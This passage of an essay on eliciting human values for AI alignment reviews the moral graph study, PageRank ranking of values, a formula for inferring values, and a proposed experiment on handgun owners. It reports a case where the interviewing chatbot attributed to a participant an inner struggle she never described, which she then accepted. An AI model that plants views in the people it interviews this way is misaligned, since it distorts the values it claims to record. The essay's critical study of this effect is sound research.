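Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot based on GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about their values. The sample represented the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. Another is about a boy who won't do his homework, and the third is about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021.

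The researchers define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects a value. The chatbot therefore asked people what they pay attention to when making the kind of choice they were describing.

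If a participant replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when she had lived by it. If she couldn't think of one, it could ask about someone she admired and what that person would notice. It then summarised her answers on an editable "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

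The interview questions about past choices could reveal conflicts between people's words and deeds, though the interviews were not designed to confront people with them. One woman first said that the girl would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision of her own, she said she had once thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. She also remembered being scared and not fully considering the outcome.

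A learner could interpret this as a change of values, since she was apparently pro-choice at the time, or as an error that she now attributes to fear. The card supports neither interpretation. "Religious Adherence" was an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion, and then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The card omitted that condition, her fear, and her concern for other people's feelings.

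### Building the moral graph

Next, the researchers merged cards that expressed the same value and asked participants which values were wiser. They counted one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learned to choose by the first no longer needed the second, because the first clarified what mattered about the second or balanced it with other concerns.

GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, such as a parent who stops trying to instil discipline and tries to spark curiosity instead. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When enough participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, each labelled with a context, such as advising someone in distress.

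Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. A simple count gives A and D one vote each. PageRank puts D first, because D's vote comes from A, which has also received a vote. This assumes that such judgements carry over from one pair to the next, which the researchers say needs more research.

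"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" argues that its method lets the values of people with relevant expertise rise to the top of the ranking. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, that value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is modest evidence, since only 22 per cent of those conversations, or about 13, produced the value. A designer who regards these women as experts on abortion should also regard people who have bought or considered buying a gun as experts on guns.

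### Agreement between Republicans and Democrats

*OpenAI x DFT* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023), the first account of the experiment, reports that Republicans and Democrats expressed slightly different values in the interviews. In many cases, though, a Republican and a Democrat who had voted for different values both judged a third value wiser than their own. In the abortion case, participants agreed that helping a confused person engage with her confusion is wiser than helping her follow her intuition. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction.

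Republicans and Democrats both said that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and Republicans said so more strongly. Republicans were more likely to say that the process had clarified their thinking, while Democrats gained more respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded most ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

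This agreement is about how a chatbot should talk to the girl. Edelman and Klingefjord say that the two parties still disagreed about abortion. An opponent and a supporter can both want a chatbot to help her think critically, just as they might both want a doctor to be patient with her. A learner can't infer from their agreement whether either of them would have an abortion or think it right.

The stories may also have produced some of the agreement, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants an equally persuasive story about the reverse change. If most of that group also said the person had become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants'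 values.

When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up in the graph, 89 per cent called the position fair. An appendix to the paper presents this figure as showing that people with a less wise value endorsed the winning one ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

### Work that builds on the moral graph

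No participant had used a model trained on the graph. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning an open-source model.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) treat the moral graph as one example of what they call thick models of value. These models record the structure of people's values and the reasons behind them, so that a system can distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fad. The paper proposes assistants that protect a user's lasting values from momentary impulses, and AI representatives that negotiate for citizens when decisions happen too fast for a vote. It describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

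### Inferring values from other values

An interview covers only a few choices, and people care about many things they will never be asked about or have a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx proposes that a learner fill these gaps by reasoning from the values it has already learned. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a learner that uses only inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds vaccinations rewarding. A learner that also models her beliefs can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict what she will think of other ways to avoid it.

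His formula for the impact of one outcome, o, on another, x, simplifies to

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big(V(x) - V(\neg x)\big)\,\big(P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big)$$

The first bracket is how much better or worse it is for her if x happens than if it doesn't. The second is how much she thinks o changes the probability of x.

In the earlier example, the neighbour's handgun gave her 2 points of safety but took away 1 point of principle. Suppose somebody offers her a free alarm that she believes would also cut the chance of a burglar hurting her from 3 to 1 per cent. Such an injury would be worth −100 points to her, so the alarm would be worth −100 × (0.01 − 0.03) = 2 points. She has no principle against alarms, so the learner can predict that she would rather have the alarm than the gun. If she thinks that, once she has the alarm, the gun would cut the risk only from 1 to 0.5 per cent,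 keeping the gun as well would add half a point of safety and still take away 1 point of principle, so she should sell it.

If she keeps the gun anyway, the learner has probably misjudged her beliefs or missed another benefit she gets from the gun. A person's other values can also suggest that an act was a mistake. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who hates anchovies but takes a can of them off a shelf. If the learner's model of Ben includes this dislike, it has reason to infer that he meant to take tuna.

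The proposal includes examples but no experiment, and it helps least with values that a person holds for their own sake. If the neighbour's objection to private handguns doesn't depend on what she thinks their effects are, the learner can't infer it from her wish for safety. The learner also needs to know what she believes about burglars, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

### Whether the interview reveals a value or creates one

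Endorsed answers are still statements to an audience, so a wish for approval can distort them. Participants knew that researchers had commissioned the interview, and questions about what they find meaningful invite flattering answers, although a chatbot may seem less judgemental than a congregation. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a falsely claimed value is hard to describe in detail, because people learn what to pay attention to only by living by a value. Yet their chatbot let people who couldn't think of an example describe someone they admired, so a hypocrite who has known an honest person could produce a convincing card about honesty. The researchers claim only that the method resists slogans and social pressure among well-meaning participants.

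The interview may also change the view it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". They cite research in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. Answers also vary with the order of the questions and with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them.

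The woman who had once thought she was pregnant shows how this could happen. The chatbot told her that she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith. She had mentioned no such struggle, but she didn't dispute it. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation, it is hard to tell what a user would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted when the model suggested it. They raise this as a problem for methods that store values as plain text, but it also applies to interviews that produce cards. In the moral graph study, 71 per cent of participants said that the process had clarified their thinking, but people might say this whether they had discovered a value of their own or adopted one the chatbot suggested.

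Kanwal and Tran therefore treat a person's preferences as changing during the interaction, partly because of what the system does and how it presents the options. They propose several limits on such systems. One is that the person should approve of the course of events in retrospect. This would not be enough alone, since persuading everyone to approve during the interview would satisfy it. Another limits how far her preferences move compared with a baseline, such as minimal intervention.

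Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 women like Dana to an interview about the conflict and another 100 to a conversation about something else. Afterwards, 60 women in the first group say that their abortion was justified, compared with 45 in the second. The 15-point difference is an estimate of the interview's average effect. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out, and the difference would not show which group's answers are closer to the women's real values. Kanwal and Tran present a theory without a new experiment, and they acknowledge that choosing a baseline and deciding which changes are improvements require normative commitments.

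People may also rationalise what they have done. In research Kanwal and Tran review, people often came to value the option they had chosen more and the one they had rejected less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Women in the Turnaway Study may have adjusted their views similarly after obtaining or being denied an abortion. If Dana was unsure about abortion before her pregnancy, a learner should be more cautious about her later explanation that her children mattered more. But she may also come to live by a reason she first offered as an excuse, in which case it has become one of her values.

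### Testing endorsed answers against later conduct

Researchers could test whether people's explanations are more than rationalisations by checking what they do when circumstances change. Guns suit such a test better than abortion, because owners can reconsider at any time. The researchers would recruit handgun owners who think private citizens should not have handguns, and people without guns who think every responsible adult should keep one. They would record each person's principle and how strongly she held it, then randomly assign her to one of three groups:

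- a chatbot shows her the conflict and interviews her about it
- she reads a neutral description of the conflict and writes her own explanation
- she has an equally long conversation about something else

Some months later, a separate team would make each person several offers and record which ones she accepted, rather than rely on her own account. The researchers would write down their predictions beforehand.

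| What the person endorses | Prediction for the owner who opposes private handguns | Prediction for the man who thinks he should have a gun |
|---|---|---|
| The principle, with the conduct as a mistake | Sells the gun and signs an agreement not to buy another | Books a firearms course with a deposit he loses if he doesn't attend |
| The principle, but something else mattered more | Sells the gun if she gets a free alarm, but refuses the agreement | Takes the course if it is free and nearby, but refuses to pay a deposit |
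| The conduct, with the principle given up | Keeps the gun whatever the offer | Ignores both courses |

If these explanations predict conduct better than people's original statements and past behaviour do, a learner has a reason to ask for them. If they don't predict conduct once circumstances change, they were probably rationalisations. A difference between the first and third groups would show that the interview had changed people's conduct, and comparing the first two would show how much the chatbot contributed. The researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 30 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another accepted an offer, and they might struggle to find that many handgun owners who object to private handguns.

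For abortion, researchers would have to rely on smaller choices. They could let women give part of their payment anonymously to a charity that supports mothers or to one that pays for abortions, and check whether the donations fit the explanations the women had endorsed.

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people wrote instructions with their earlier choices in view. This tested part of this design, but the choices involved no moral principle. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report comparing their participants' cards with their later behaviour. Edelman and colleagues still list as an open question whether values elicited in this way can reliably guide an AI agent to behave as users would endorse.
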